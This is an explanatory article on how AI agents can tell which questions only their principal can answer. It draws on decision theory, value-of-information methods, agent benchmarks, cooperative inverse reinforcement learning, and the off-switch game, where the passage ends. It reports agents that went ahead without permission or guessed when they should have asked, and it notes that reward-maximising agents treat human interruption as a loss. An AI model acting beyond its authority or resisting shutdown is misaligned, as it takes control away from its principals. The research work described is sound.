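# How an AI agent can tell which questions only its principal can answer

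## What makes a question one that only the principal can answer?

An AI agent is a software system, usually built around a large language model, that carries out tasks for someone, such as sending emails, editing calendars, moving files, placing orders and changing code. The person or organisation it acts for is its principal. Both terms come from the law. The American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006) defines agency as the relationship that arises when one person agrees that another will act on their behalf and under their control, and the other consents. Stockbrokers and employees work this way, and they all face the difficulty that no instruction covers everything.

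An agent can answer some questions itself by looking something up, running a test or doing a calculation. Other questions depend on what the principal wants, what only the principal knows, or what the principal will permit. An agent that cannot tell these two kinds of question apart will either ask its principal too often or guess when it should ask.

*Clarify the User or Verify the World?* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) illustrates both failures with an airline customer who asks an agent to "move me to a later flight". The request is underspecified because several actions would satisfy it as worded, but not all of them are what the customer wants. In one run, the agent finds out what the customer prefers but then asks for a ticket number that it could have retrieved with its own tools, and the task stalls. In another, it retrieves the reservation and the available flights but never finds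 out what "later" means, and it books the wrong flight. In the successful run, it asks the customer about the preference and checks everything else in the airline's system.

### What the agent can find out and what it has to be given

Decision theory offers a standard way to take such a choice apart. Let *a* stand for an action open to the agent and *s* for a state the world might be in. The expected utility of the action is

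EU(a) = Σ P(s) · U(a, s)

where P(s) is the probability of the state, U(a, s) is how good the outcome would be if the agent took that action in that state, and the sum runs over all the states. The best action is the one with the highest total. The formula is essentially that of the statistician Leonard Savage, whose 1954 theory the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) sets out. In Savage's scheme people have beliefs about states and desires about outcomes. Whether to take an umbrella on a walk depends on how likely rain is, which is a matter of belief, and on how much the walker minds getting wet, which is not.

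Savage had in mind one person who supplies both the probabilities (P) and the utilities (U), but delegation splits them between the agent and the principal. Decision analysts, who apply the theory to practical problems, were used to working with the two separately. *Decision Analysis and Expert Systems* (Henrion, Breese and Horvitz, 1991) describes how the analyst replaces one hard judgement about what to do with simpler judgements about how probable events are and how much people like the possible outcomes. An AI agent can often judge the probabilities better than its principal because it can read a whole database in seconds, but it has to get the utilities from the principal.

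To illustrate the split with numbers, suppose two later flights have seats, one at two o'clock and one at six. Switching to the six o'clock flight is free, but switching to the two o'clock flight may cost 90 dollars, depending on the fare rules. Let *v* be the dollar value to this traveller of leaving at two instead of six, and let *p* be the probability that the fee applies. If the six o'clock flight counts as zero, the expected utility of the two o'clock flight is *v* − 90*p*. An agent that has not read the fare rules might set *p* at one half, which gives *v* − 45. After the agent reads them, *p* becomes 0 or 1.

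Suppose the two o'clock flight carries a fee of 90, and let v be how much leaving at two instead of six is worth to the traveller. After the fee, the two o'clock flight is worth v − 90 more than the six o'clock, so it is the right choice for a traveller whose v is 150 and the wrong one for a traveller whose v is 30. The agent can't learn which traveller it has from the airline's database. If the rules waive the fee, the agent only needs the sign of v, which is whether the traveller would rather leave at two or at six. Looking up the rules can therefore narrow the question, but the principal still has to answer it.

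Decision theorists measure utility by asking people to compare gambles with certain outcomes, which suggests that v is not just another fact, hidden in the traveller's head as the fare rules are hidden in a file. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, someone prefers a holiday in Cardiff to one in Bangkok, and Bangkok to Amsterdam. To find out how close Bangkok comes to Cardiff, a theorist can offer them a lottery in which they go to Cardiff if they win and Amsterdam if they lose, and ask what chance of winning would make it exactly as attractive as Bangkok for certain. If they answer three quarters, Bangkok is three quarters of the way from Amsterdam to Cardiff on their scale. Someone else with the same ranking might answer one tenth, and no guidebook could show that either of them was mistaken.

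### Four kinds of unknown

P and U do not quite cover everything an agent may be missing. The agent cannot find out some facts that belong under P, and permission is neither a probability nor a utility. It helps to distinguish four kinds of unknown.

| Kind of unknown | In the flight example | Who can settle it | Why |
|---|---|---|---|
| World-side fact | The ticket number, the fare rules, the free seats | The agent | It can look |
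| Private fact | Who else is travelling, on a booking the agent cannot see | The principal | Access |
| Preference | Whether leaving four hours earlier is worth 90 dollars | The principal | Ownership |
| Authorisation | Whether the agent may charge the traveller's card | The principal | Authority |

In customer-service tasks, most of the missing information is about the world. The other three kinds differ in why the agent must ask and in what would make the question unnecessary, though they are easy to lump together because the agent must ask the same person about all of them.

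With better access, an agent could learn a private fact without asking the principal. In *AppWorld-UL* (2026), a benchmark of agents that work with apps and users, a customer might say "return the shirt I bought last week" when the order history holds several recent shirts. The customer knows which one they meant, but the agent can't find out on its own. If the customer's inbox had contained a note about the shirt not fitting, and the agent had been able to read the inbox, it could have found the answer there. Whether only the principal can supply a private fact therefore depends on the agent's tools, and can change when someone connects a new one.

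More access does not help in the same way with a preference. *Ask Less, Ask Better* (Zhang, Rezaeian and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that finds a larger size in stock, which does not establish that the shopper wants to exchange for it. The paper's agent keeps a verbatim record of what the user has told it, separate from what its tools have found, so that it does not confuse the two. Preferences also differ from private facts because the principal may not have formed them yet. The traveller already knows who else is on the flight, but may never have thought about whether four hours are worth 90 dollars. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, many philosophers deny that a rational person must have a ranking of every pair of options. When the principal has no ranking yet, the agent has nothing to discover, and its question prompts them to make up their mind.

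Authorisation is different because even a perfect prediction may not be enough. The agent might be all but certain that this traveller would pay the fee, and still lack permission to spend the traveller's money. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), a study of rules that users write for their agents, states that "user preference is not task authorization." Similarly, in the law of agency, the American Law Institute's wording gives an agent actual authority if it reasonably believes that the principal wishes it to act, but the belief must accord with the principal's "manifestations", meaning what the principal has conveyed to the agent, so a shrewd guess about the principal's character is not enough.

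*DelegationBench* (Pochampally, 2026), a set of 156 short scenarios about when agents should ask, distinguishes "Which of the two final_report.pdf files do you mean?" from "May I permanently delete this file?" An agent asking the second question may know every relevant fact and still need permission. The paper also provides some evidence that the two kinds of question differ in practice. Whenever an agent ended its turn with a question, the experimenters replied with the same plain yes, which fully answers "may I?" but is a poor answer to "which?" or "when?". The agent went on to take the action after 117 of 120 simple permission questions, but only a third of the time after asking about timing and 65 per cent of the time after offering an alternative.

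None of this means that an agent needs permission for each step. Authority extends to acts "necessary or incidental" to the principal's objectives, as the agent reasonably understands them. Open Casebook's *Agency* (2025) has a driver who carries a package across the country and may buy petrol on the way without asking. It also has an agent who buys first-edition books and may sign the purchase contract, but not a contract with a clause that sends the buyer's unrelated injury claims to arbitration. By the same reasoning "move me to a later flight" surely covers giving up the old seat. Does it cover a 90-dollar fee? People could reasonably disagree, and they do disagree about cases like this. The three computer-science students who labelled Pochampally's scenarios agreed only moderately on whether the agent should act at once, and less on what it should do otherwise: ask permission, ask for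 a missing fact, or refuse. (Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement that corrects for chance and reaches 1 when agreement is perfect, was 0.54 for the first judgement and 0.44 for the full set of four responses.)

A single unknown can also fall under two headings, and some choices can't be sorted at all. The extra fee for the two o'clock flight is a matter of preference, because the traveller has to weigh it against four hours, and of authorisation, because it would go on the traveller's card. The agent can settle both by asking, "The two o'clock flight costs 90 dollars extra. Shall I book it?"

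### Imagining two principals

To test whether a choice depends on a preference, an agent can hold every fact fixed and imagine two reasonable principals who want different things. If the best action differs between them, the agent cannot settle the choice by further research. In the notation above, the agent keeps P fixed, tries two different but sensible versions of U, and checks whether the best action changes. Preferences do not decide the matter if the action stays the same, as when two travellers feel very differently about airports but want the same flight. In a closely related method from Li and colleagues, the agent asks the user when plausible readings of the user's goal lead to different next actions.

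The agent should ask whether to pay the 90-dollar fee for the two o'clock flight, because two reasonable travellers could choose differently even if they both understood the fare rules and were free all day. One hates waiting and would gladly pay to avoid an afternoon in the terminal, while the other would rather read a book and keep the money. The agent should look up the ticket number itself, because every traveller wants it to use the correct one.

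The test can give the wrong answer when the principal knows a relevant fact that the agent doesn't. Suppose the choice is between a non-stop flight at six with no fee and a flight at five with a change of planes and a 90-dollar fee. Both land at about the same time. Any two reasonable travellers the agent imagines would take the six o'clock flight, so it books that one without asking. But this traveller's young daughter is on the five o'clock flight, under a booking made by her other parent. The agent could hold fixed only the facts it knew, and it didn't know which flight the daughter was on.

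The mistake can lead to another. The traveller complains and moves to the five o'clock flight, and the agent sees someone pay more for a worse connection and records a preference for early departures. On the next trip, when the daughter is at home, it pays 90 dollars to satisfy a preference the traveller doesn't have. *VitaBench 2.0* (2026), a benchmark for personal assistants, contains similar tasks, in which the right action depends on both a conditional preference and a circumstance that the agent cannot infer from its memory or the request. A sensible addition to the test is therefore to check whether this particular person might know something the agent cannot see that would reverse the choice.

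The test also cannot establish authorisation. In one of Pochampally's examples, a user tells the agent to tidy away the generated files among their downloads. The agent can reasonably move an automatically made thumbnail to the Trash, where the user can recover it for 30 days. Deleting it permanently would need this user's permission, which the agent cannot get by imagining other principals who would be happy to see it gone.

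The test also depends heavily on what counts as "reasonable". An agent with too narrow an idea of what reasonable people want will find agreement everywhere and never ask, while one with too broad an idea will treat nearly every detail as a matter of preference, because someone cares even about the type of aircraft. The test can identify what kind of question the agent is facing, but not whether asking it is worth anyone's time.

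### Asking too much and asking too little

Over-asking means asking the principal needless questions, and asking for the ticket number is a typical case. When Li and colleagues went through recorded customer-service runs step by step, they identified 19,022 points of uncertainty, and at 645 of them the problem was a question that the agent could have answered by retrieval. Such questions take up the principal's attention and cause delay, and the principal may not have the answer to hand (few people know their ticket number).

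Zhang and colleagues measure how much of the user's attention an agent's questions take up. Each question counts as one unit, plus up to one more if it is hard to read and up to one more if it was avoidable. A question counts as fully worth asking only if the answer is missing from the conversation, the tools cannot retrieve it, the task needs it and the user can supply it. The measure leaves out confirmations that the task's rules require, so it mostly covers questions about information and taste, and covers permission less. Language models played the users, and eight models served as agents. With no limit on questions, the agents asked an average of 2.84 per session. Limits of one to three questions reduced the attention used by between 36 and 73 per cent, and the agents kept 86 to 94 per cent of the task reward they had earned without a limit. Many of the questions had evidently added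 very little to the reward, though the loss of 6 to 14 per cent shows that some were needed.

An agent under-asks when it guesses instead of asking a question it needed to ask, which makes the outcome worse. In a case from *Exploring Agentic Tool-Calling Decisions via Uncertainty-Aligned Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a user wants to add a company's stock to a watchlist but does not name the company. The agent assumes Apple and adds it. The user then names Zeta Corp, and the agent adds that too but leaves Apple on the list.

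Human agents have made more expensive guesses. In July 1972 a St Louis customer named David Leahy told his broker to buy 1,000 shares of Occidental Petroleum when the market opened. Trading in the stock was halted, and an order placed during the halt would be filled at a "pool" price when trading resumed, while an order placed afterwards would get the competitive market price. The broker guessed and ordered during the halt. He bought the shares at $18.25, when the stock was already selling at $16. Leahy refused to pay. The firm sold the shares at $13.25, about $5,000 less than the purchase price, and sued him for the loss.

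In *R. Rowland & Co. v. Leahy*, the Supreme Court of Missouri ruled against the firm. Donnelly (1978) wrote for the court that the broker should have seen that the instruction had two readings, and that he "took the risk" by acting without going back to the customer. Under the rule Donnelly relied on, an agent may act on a reasonable reading of an ambiguous instruction, even a wrong one, if it has no reason to notice the ambiguity. If it should notice, it is ordinarily no longer authorised to act and has a duty to ask. The rule connects two of the four kinds of unknown, because doubt about what the principal wants can take away the permission the agent thought it had.

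Pochampally's figures show no neat trade-off between asking too little and asking too much. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol went ahead in 54.8 per cent of the cases where most annotators would have held back, and held back in 19.4 per cent of the cases where most would have gone ahead. For Google's Gemini 3.6 Flash, the figures were 25.3 and 23.5 per cent. Gemini made far fewer unwarranted moves and was only slightly more hesitant. There were only three annotators, all students, but a gap of that size is hard to explain by a general difference in caution, and suggests that some models are better than others at recognising which cases call for a question.

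## When is asking worth its cost?

Some questions that only the principal can answer are still not worth asking. Decision theorists judge a question by its value of information, which is how much hearing the answer before deciding improves the expected outcome. Howard Raiffa and Robert Schlaifer set out the idea in *Applied Statistical Decision Theory* (1961), and Ronald Howard developed it in "Information Value Theory" (1966).

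To use it, an agent has to treat the principal's preferences as something it can be more or less sure about. It doesn't know U, but it can list several things the principal might want and give each a probability. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, apply the theory to language-model agents in this form. Let θ stand for one of the things the principal might want, b(θ) for the probability the agent gives it, and U(θ, a) for how good action *a* would be if the principal did want θ. An agent that acts now can expect at best

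V(b) = max over a of Σ b(θ) · U(θ, a)

If it first asks a question *q*, it will hear some answer *y*, revise its probabilities from b to b_y, and then choose. The value of the question is

VoI(q) = Σ p(y) · V(b_y) − V(b)

where p(y) is the probability of hearing *y*. The agent should ask if VoI(q) is greater than *c*, the cost of the question to the principal.

Suppose the principal wants A with probability 0.7 and B with probability 0.3, and the right choice is worth 10 and the wrong one 0. Choosing A without asking is worth 7 on average. If the agent asks and the principal gives a perfectly reliable answer, the agent will choose correctly and get 10. The answer is therefore worth 3, and the agent should ask if the question burdens the principal by less than 3.

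A question is worth less when the person may misread it or the agent may misread the reply. If the reply points to the right option only 80 per cent of the time, the agent can expect 8 after hearing it, so the question is worth 1. At 70 per cent the question is worth nothing, because a reply of "B" would only cancel out the agent's original lean towards A, and the agent might as well choose A whatever it hears.

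### Why a free answer cannot hurt an ideal agent

For an ideal agent, the value of a question can fall to zero but not below it. Let *p* be the probability that the principal wants A. Choosing A is worth 10*p* and choosing B is worth 10(1 − *p*). Plotted against *p*, these are two straight lines that cross at *p* = 0.5, and an agent that always takes the better option follows their V-shaped upper edge. At *p* = 0.7, the edge's height is 7. A perfect answer moves the agent to *p* = 1 with probability 0.7 and to *p* = 0 with probability 0.3. Those positions still average 0.7, but the edge's height is 10 at both, so the answer raises the expected value from 7 to 10.

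The same holds for any number of options. The value of each fixed action is a straight line in the agent's probabilities, and the upper edge of a set of straight lines can bend upwards but never downwards. Mathematicians call such a curve convex. By a result known as Jensen's inequality, the average height of a convex curve over several points is at least its height at their average:

Σ p(y) · V(b_y) ≥ V(b)

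The two sides are equal when the same action is best after every possible answer.

The statistician I. J. Good published the best-known proof in 1967. Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, finds forerunners in an unpublished note by Frank Ramsey and a 1931 paper by Hosiasson. But the conclusion holds only under certain assumptions, and Schwarz, in *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*, calls the unrestricted version "clearly false". One assumption is that asking does not change how well any of the actions will turn out. An agent planning a surprise party would break this assumption by asking the guest of honour which cake they would like, because the question could spoil the surprise.

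Good's theorem also assumes that the person has definite probabilities and utilities. *Can free evidence be bad?* shows that the theorem does not extend to people whose beliefs or desires are imprecise, at least under the main theories of how such people should decide. A traveller who has never settled how much four hours are worth arguably has imprecise desires.

### When the principal can correct a mistake

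So far a wrong choice has been final. Suppose instead that the principal can correct it at a cost of *k*. Acting now is then worth 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × (10 − *k*), or 10 − 0.3*k*, while asking first is worth 10 − *c*. The agent should ask only if *c* is less than 0.3*k*. If a correction costs 2, asking is worthwhile only if it costs less than 0.6, a fifth of the limit when a wrong choice was final.

If the action is irreversible, the threshold goes back up to 3, and it is higher still if the wrong choice does damage as well as missing the benefit. If that damage is 20, acting now is worth only 1 and the question is worth 9. The question's value stops rising at 10, however bad the mistake would be. Once acting on a guess is worse than doing nothing, which counts as 0 here, the agent's alternative to asking is to do nothing.

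Often only one of the options is irreversible. Suppose there is a 0.7 probability that the principal wants an old file gone. Doing what they want is worth 10, and permanently deleting a file they wanted to keep is worth 0. Keeping a file they wanted gone is worth 9, because they can still delete it later. Deleting now then has an expected value of 7, while keeping the file has an expected value of 0.3 × 10 + 0.7 × 9 = 9.3. The agent does better to keep the file, even though the principal probably wants it gone, and asking first would add only 0.7. An agent that can find a reversible step may therefore have much less need to ask.

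All this assumes that the principal notices the mistake. If they would notice only half the time, and correcting it subtracts 2 from the result's value, acting now is worth 8.2 and the question is worth 1.8 instead of 0.6. Agents have less reason to act before asking when they work out of sight or hand over more than anyone will read.

### Uncertainty that makes no difference

One shortcut is to ask the question that would reduce the agent's uncertainty most. Information theorists measure uncertainty by entropy, −Σ b(θ) log₂ b(θ), in bits. Two equally likely possibilities have an entropy of one bit, and a 70–30 split has about 0.88. A question's information gain is how much its answer is expected to reduce entropy.

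Information gain doesn't measure whether an answer will change what the agent does. If the agent has no idea whether a traveller prefers an aisle or a window seat, asking gains a full bit. But if the plane has only one seat left, the answer is useless, because the agent will book that seat either way. Information gain also doesn't reflect the stakes. Resolving a 70–30 doubt gains 0.88 bits whether the doubt is about which font to use or which bank account to pay.

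An agent that asks until it is, say, 90 per cent confident also ignores how much a correct answer is worth. Dong and colleagues tested this with two versions of twenty questions. In one, the agent earned 1 point for identifying an animal out of 100. In the other, it earned 10 points for diagnosing a patient with one of 15 diseases. Each question took away 0.05 points in both versions. In the diagnosis they chose as an illustration, the agent with the 90 per cent rule stopped after nine questions and wrongly settled on irritable bowel syndrome. An agent that calculated the value of information put the value of asking at 0.70 points at that stage, continued to a thirteenth question, and correctly diagnosed constipation. In the animal game, this second agent stopped after eight questions and correctly guessed alpaca, though it was only 55 per cent confident. The agent with the 90 per cent rule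 needed seventeen questions to reach the same answer.

The averages fit the pattern less neatly than those two cases. With OpenAI's GPT-4.1 as the model, the agent that calculated the value of information asked more questions than the 90 per cent agent even about animals (11.5 against 8.5). It also identified more of them (74 per cent against 59), but that advantage didn't come from asking less. The agent did ask less when it had to predict which of three flights a user would choose after seeing five of their earlier choices. There it asked about one and a half questions and matched the reward of an agent that always asked four.

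### How REVOIR decides whether to ask

The formula needs a list of what the principal might mean and a forecast of how they would reply, and for most requests neither is available. In *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026) use a language model to generate both. Their method, REVOIR, treats the conversation as an assistance game, a model in which a person and an agent share one goal that only the person knows at the start.

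One of the tasks in REVOIR comes from *CondAmbigQA* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025), a set of 2,000 ambiguous queries, each paired with the conditions under which different answers are correct. For example, the answer to "When did the US leave the gold standard?" is 1933 if the user means the end of domestic convertibility, 1968 if they mean the end of the legal requirement to back the currency with gold reserves, and 1971 if they mean the end of international convertibility.

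1. The model writes up to five hypotheses about what the user means and scores each from 0 to 10 for how well it fits the conversation. Rescaled to add up to 1, the scores serve as probabilities. They might come out at 0.5 for 1971, 0.3 for 1933 and 0.2 for 1968.
2. It drafts an answer and scores it under every hypothesis. An answer that gives only 1971 does well under one and badly under the others. The weighted average, less the cost of reading the answer, is the value of acting now.
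3. It writes five candidate questions. For each of them it plays the user once under every hypothesis and writes the reply that such a user would give.
4. After each imagined reply it revises its probabilities, drafts a new answer and scores that. The average over the replies, less the cost of reading the question and writing the reply, is the value of asking.
5. If the best question is worth more than acting now, the agent asks it and starts again with the real reply. Otherwise it answers.

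When the user can correct a bad answer, REVOIR adds the expected value of a second attempt to the value of acting. It estimates the chance of a correction as 1 minus the probability of its leading hypothesis, so a probability of 0.7 gives a chance of 0.3, as in the 0.3*k* rule above.

The convexity argument assumed an agent that picks the best of a fixed set, but REVOIR drafts only one response at a time in this task. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues prove a weaker guarantee for this situation, which gives an agent less reason to ask if it uses the principal's answers poorly. Suppose rewards span a range D, and each draft comes within ε of the best possible with probability at least 1 − δ. With K drafts, asking is still worthwhile, before subtracting its cost, if the ideal gain from the principal's answer exceeds ε + (D − ε)δ^K. For example, if D = 10, ε = 0.5 and δ = 0.2, the ideal gain must exceed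 2.4 with one draft, a threshold that the question worth 3 narrowly passes. With three drafts, it need only exceed about 0.6.

### What happened on ambiguous questions

In the CondAmbigQA tests, GPT-4o-mini simulated a user who had one of the conditions in mind, and also graded the final answer from 0 to 1. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues compared REVOIR with several alternatives, including REIGN and ReAct. REIGN is the same method but uses information gain in place of the value of a better answer. ReAct is a standard way of prompting a model to write a line of reasoning before each action and to ask the user a question if it thinks it should.

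With Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from Meta, there wasn't much room for improvement. Answering immediately scored 0.495, and an agent that had seen the correct answer and only rephrased it scored 0.619. REVOIR scored between 0.537 and 0.553, asking between 1.9 and 5.6 questions depending on how long the user allowed messages to be. REIGN scored between 0.523 and 0.540 and asked up to 9.1 questions. It kept asking because its certainty was still rising, even though its answers weren't improving. Plain ReAct scored 0.541 with 3.8 questions, about the same as REVOIR with a similar number. REVOIR's calculation helped more with the larger models, Llama-3.1-70B and GPT-5.4-mini, where it gave more accurate answers than every version of ReAct.

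REVOIR asked fewer questions when users could correct it, as it should under the theory. At the longest message length, it went from 5.6 questions to 2.6, and users made 1.3 corrections on average. REIGN went from 9.1 questions to 8.5, plus 1.7 corrections, with about the same accuracy.

Giving a model more time to think did not have this effect. The experimenters ran ReAct on GPT-5.4-mini at five levels of reasoning effort. Above the "low" setting, the model asked very few questions, and its accuracy rose only slightly and unevenly. They found similar trends with Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite and Claude Haiku 4.5. They suggest that the models use the extra reasoning to compose a better answer rather than to check whether they have understood the question. The question counts fit that explanation but don't prove it. All three models are small and cheap, so stronger ones may behave differently.

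Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite also answered some ambiguous questions by covering several readings at once, instead of asking or guessing. When someone asked who played Santa in *Miracle on 34th Street*, it listed actors from five film and television versions. With some reasoning switched on, its direct answers like this outscored every method that asked questions, partly because the grading didn't penalize length. Still, covering several readings is often sensible in a written answer. An agent that books flights can't do the same, so question-answering tests probably understate how much agents gain from asking before they act.

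### What happened in the kitchen

In *ADAPT* (Patel, Puig and colleagues, 2025), the agent does have to act. It prepares breakfast in a text-based simulation of a house for one of 16 invented people, each with about 14 preferences, such as non-dairy milk or drinks before food. Five or six of these preferences apply to a typical task. The agent is not told the preferences, but it can ask a language model that plays the person. The score is the share of applicable preferences that the finished breakfast satisfies, and a dish the agent never makes counts as violating every preference about it.

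These are the results for people the fine-tuned model had not met in training:

| Method | Preferences satisfied | Questions asked |
|---|---|---|
| Never asks | 28.6% | 0 |
| ReAct | 36.8% | 2.4 |
| Model fine-tuned to ask | 42.9% | 9.5 |
| Asks before every action | 50.8% | 22.4 |
| REVOIR, no examples | 49.5% | 2.2 |
| REVOIR, with example profiles | 56.0% | 2.0 |
| Knows the preferences from the start | 65.5% | 0 |

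For people the fine-tuned model had trained on, it satisfied 44.1 per cent of preferences, while REVOIR with example profiles satisfied 58.8 per cent. Across both groups, REVOIR satisfied 56 to 59 per cent, compared with 43 to 44 per cent for the fine-tuned model, and asked about a fifth as many questions. The 58.8 per cent figure overstates REVOIR's performance because the examples in its prompt included the true profile of the person it was serving. The 56.0 per cent figure is fairer because those examples described other people. The strictest comparison uses the 49.5 per cent figure, which is still more than six points above the fine-tuned model's.

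Two questions did as much as 22 partly because the agent that asked before every action wasted many of its turns. Patel and colleagues found that it asked things like "Is the stove set to medium heat?", which it could have checked for itself, and missed chances to ask about preferences.

The value-of-information rule accounts for only part of REVOIR's success, because an agent needs a decent idea of what people might want before it can calculate what a question is worth. The best versions of REVOIR kept a separate probability for each possible preference. When Nguyen-Hien and colleagues had it weigh whole profiles instead, without examples, it satisfied between 33 and 36 per cent of the preferences of people in the same group, no better than ReAct.

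### Where the calculation goes wrong

REVOIR and the method of Dong and colleagues both look only one question ahead, so they can miss questions that are useful only in combination. Suppose a hotel is certain to be worth 6 to a traveller. A cheap flat is worth 10 if they mind neither sharing a bathroom nor arriving after midnight, and 0 otherwise. Each condition has an independent 50% chance of being met, so the flat is worth 2.5 on average and the agent initially favours the hotel. One favourable answer raises the flat's expected value to 5, still below the hotel's 6, so each question seems worthless by itself. Knowing both answers would raise the expected outcome from 6 to 7. In this case the agent could ask about both points in one question, but it would have to think of combining them.

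The estimates can also be too optimistic. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, Dong and colleagues raised the penalty for each question in steps from 0.01 to 0.20. Their agent beat the best tuned alternative at the three lowest penalties, by up to 1.36 points, and lost to it at the two highest. At 0.20, an agent that never asked scored 0 and theirs scored −0.96. An agent with accurate estimates would not, on average, do worse than one that never asks, so this one must have overestimated the value of its questions. The models' probabilities were less accurate for diseases than for animals, and a correct diagnosis earned ten times as many points, which would have magnified any error.

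Simulated users may also behave differently from real ones. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues asked nine people to judge, as if they were the user, whether the agent's last answer would have satisfied them. Their judgments matched the simulated user's in 72 of 89 conversations, but they would have rejected only eight of the 18 answers that it rejected. In six of the disputed cases, the answer looked satisfactory but conflicted with what the user was supposed to have meant. This suggests that real people would let some mistakes pass, so later correction is less useful, and asking first more useful, than the simulations imply. REVOIR still performed well when the simulated user dismissed a fifth of its questions with replies such as "Just go with your best guess", but this tests only one of the ways in which real users can be difficult.

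Someone also has to set *c*, the cost of the principal's time. Dong and colleagues use a fixed cost per question. In the CondAmbigQA tests, REVOIR lets the user set a word limit and messages within it have no cost, so REVOIR can ask up to ten short questions, the most the tests allowed. It stops sooner if it no longer expects another question to improve its answer. In the kitchen, each question had a cost of 0.0005, on a scale where satisfying every preference was worth 1. The results are therefore weak evidence of how REVOIR would treat a busy person who hates interruptions.

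A rough estimate of *c*, the cost of asking, is often good enough. If a traveller values their time at 40 dollars an hour, a question that takes 30 seconds costs them about 33 cents. If guessing carries a 30 per cent chance of wasting 90 dollars, the expected loss is 27 dollars, so asking is worthwhile unless the estimate of *c* is too low by a factor of about 80. The exact figure matters when the stakes are small. An agent that gets it wrong in those cases does little harm each time, but may well become tiresome after a hundred such errors.

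The formula treats an answer only as evidence, so no value of *c* will make it account for authorisation. Suppose an agent is 99 per cent sure that the traveller would agree to a charge on their card. By the calculation above, asking is worth 0.1, so a question that costs 0.5 isn't worth asking. That calculation leaves out the permission that the traveller's "yes" would also give.

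## Why would an agent uncertain about its goal defer to a person?

The value-of-information rule suits an agent that tries to do what its principal wants and treats its idea of what that is as a guess. Reinforcement learning, a common way to build agents that learn from experience, does not automatically produce such an agent. Designers write a reward function, a formula that scores outcomes, and train the agent to maximize its score. The formula is the agent's goal, so the agent has no reason to ask whether the formula matches what anyone wanted, and a person who interrupts the agent lowers its score.

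Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (CIRL), proposed giving the agent the person's own goal without telling it what that goal is. CIRL builds on inverse reinforcement learning, in which a machine watches someone act and infers the reward they seem to be pursuing. The older method has two faults. The first is that a robot that watches people make coffee might try to get coffee for itself, which designers can fix by having it always pursue the person's reward. The second, which is harder to fix, is that the method assumes people act as efficiently as they can, and someone who makes coffee efficiently teaches an onlooker little. A good teacher explains the steps, shows where the spare coffee is and answers questions.

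### One goal, which only the person can see

A CIRL game, an early version of what researchers now call an assistance game, has these parts:

- a set of states *s* that the world can be in
- a set of actions for the person, a_H, and another for the agent, a_R
- the probability of each next state, given the current state and both actions
- a set of possible goals, each written θ
- a reward R(s, a_H, a_R; θ), which depends on the goal
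- a starting probability for each combination of state and goal
- a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, which makes later rewards count for less

The starting state and the goal, θ, are chosen at random. The person sees θ, while the agent knows only how likely each possible goal was to be chosen. At every step, both see the state, choose an action, see what the other did and receive the same reward. Each does best by maximizing the total discounted reward.

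The shared reward gives the person a reason to teach the robot. Suppose a person and a robot make office supplies, where a paperclip is worth θ to the person and a staple is worth 1 − θ. The person makes two items while the robot watches. The robot then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. If θ is 0.49, staples are worth slightly more, so someone working alone would make two of them. But the robot would then make another 90, and 92 staples are worth 92 × 0.51, or about 46.9. If the person makes one of each, the robot makes 50 of each, and the total is worth 51. The person gives up 0.02 on their own turn and gains about 4 overall. In the best joint strategy, the person makes one of each whenever θ is between 41/92 and 51/92, while someone who ignored the robot would do so only if θ were exactly one half.

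Games in which both players hold private information are extremely hard to solve. In CIRL the only private information is θ, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that the game therefore reduces to a partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP, in which a single decision-maker chooses a series of actions without seeing part of the state, in this case θ. From one step to the next, the agent needs to remember only the visible part of the current state and its probabilities for θ.

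The single decision-maker in this proof is an imaginary coordinator, who gives the person a rule for what to do under every possible θ before the person learns the real one. With three actions and ten possible goals, there are 3¹⁰, or 59,049, such rules at each step. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) reduces the computation by an exponential factor and removes the requirement that the person be perfectly rational. But real people don't agree on a strategy with their software in advance, so the solution is better treated as the most a pair could achieve than as a prediction of what they will do.

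### Questions without a rule to ask

A question is one of the agent's possible actions and a reply is one of the person's, although the definition does not mention questions. Asking which flight someone prefers does not change anyone's flight, but the answer changes the agent's probabilities for θ and so improves what it does next. An agent that plans ahead will ask when that improvement outweighs the delay. The discount factor γ already accounts for the delay. If γ is 0.95, a question that takes one step reduces the value of everything after it by 5 per cent.

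Rohin Shah, who co-wrote "Benefits of Assistance over Reward Learning" (2020), explained on the podcast TalkRL how an assistance game differs from learning the goal first and pursuing it afterwards. In his example, a robot has to bake a pie for Alice, who is at the office and can't be reached. It doesn't know whether she wants apple, blueberry or cherry, but the crust is the same for all three. In an assistance game, the robot can plan to make the crust, wait for Alice, ask her about the filling and then finish the pie. A system that learns what Alice wants in one module and acts on it in another can't make that plan, because the acting module can't ask questions.

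The separation also produces silly questions. A household robot whose first module only has to learn Alice's reward function might sensibly ask when she likes to eat dinner. It would also ask what colour she would paint her house and where she would want to hide if aliens came from Mars, because those answers are part of her reward function too. A robot that learns and plans at the same time can work out that the answer about aliens will probably never matter, and put off asking until a landing looks likely. It applies the value-of-information rule to its whole plan, asking only about preferences that could change something it expects to do.

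Shah and his co-authors also show that the advantage disappears if all the communication has to happen before any of the work. In that case, an assistance game is equivalent to learning the reward and then acting on it.

### Deriving the off-switch game

The argument extends from asking people questions to letting them say no. In *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016), the agent has one action in mind, worth U to the person. The person knows U, and the agent has only probabilities for it. The agent can act at once, propose the action and wait, or switch itself off. The payoffs are the same for both of them:

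| The agent | The person would allow it | The person would switch it off |
|---|---|---|
| Acts at once | U | U |
| Proposes the action and waits | U | 0 |
| Switches itself off | 0 | 0 |

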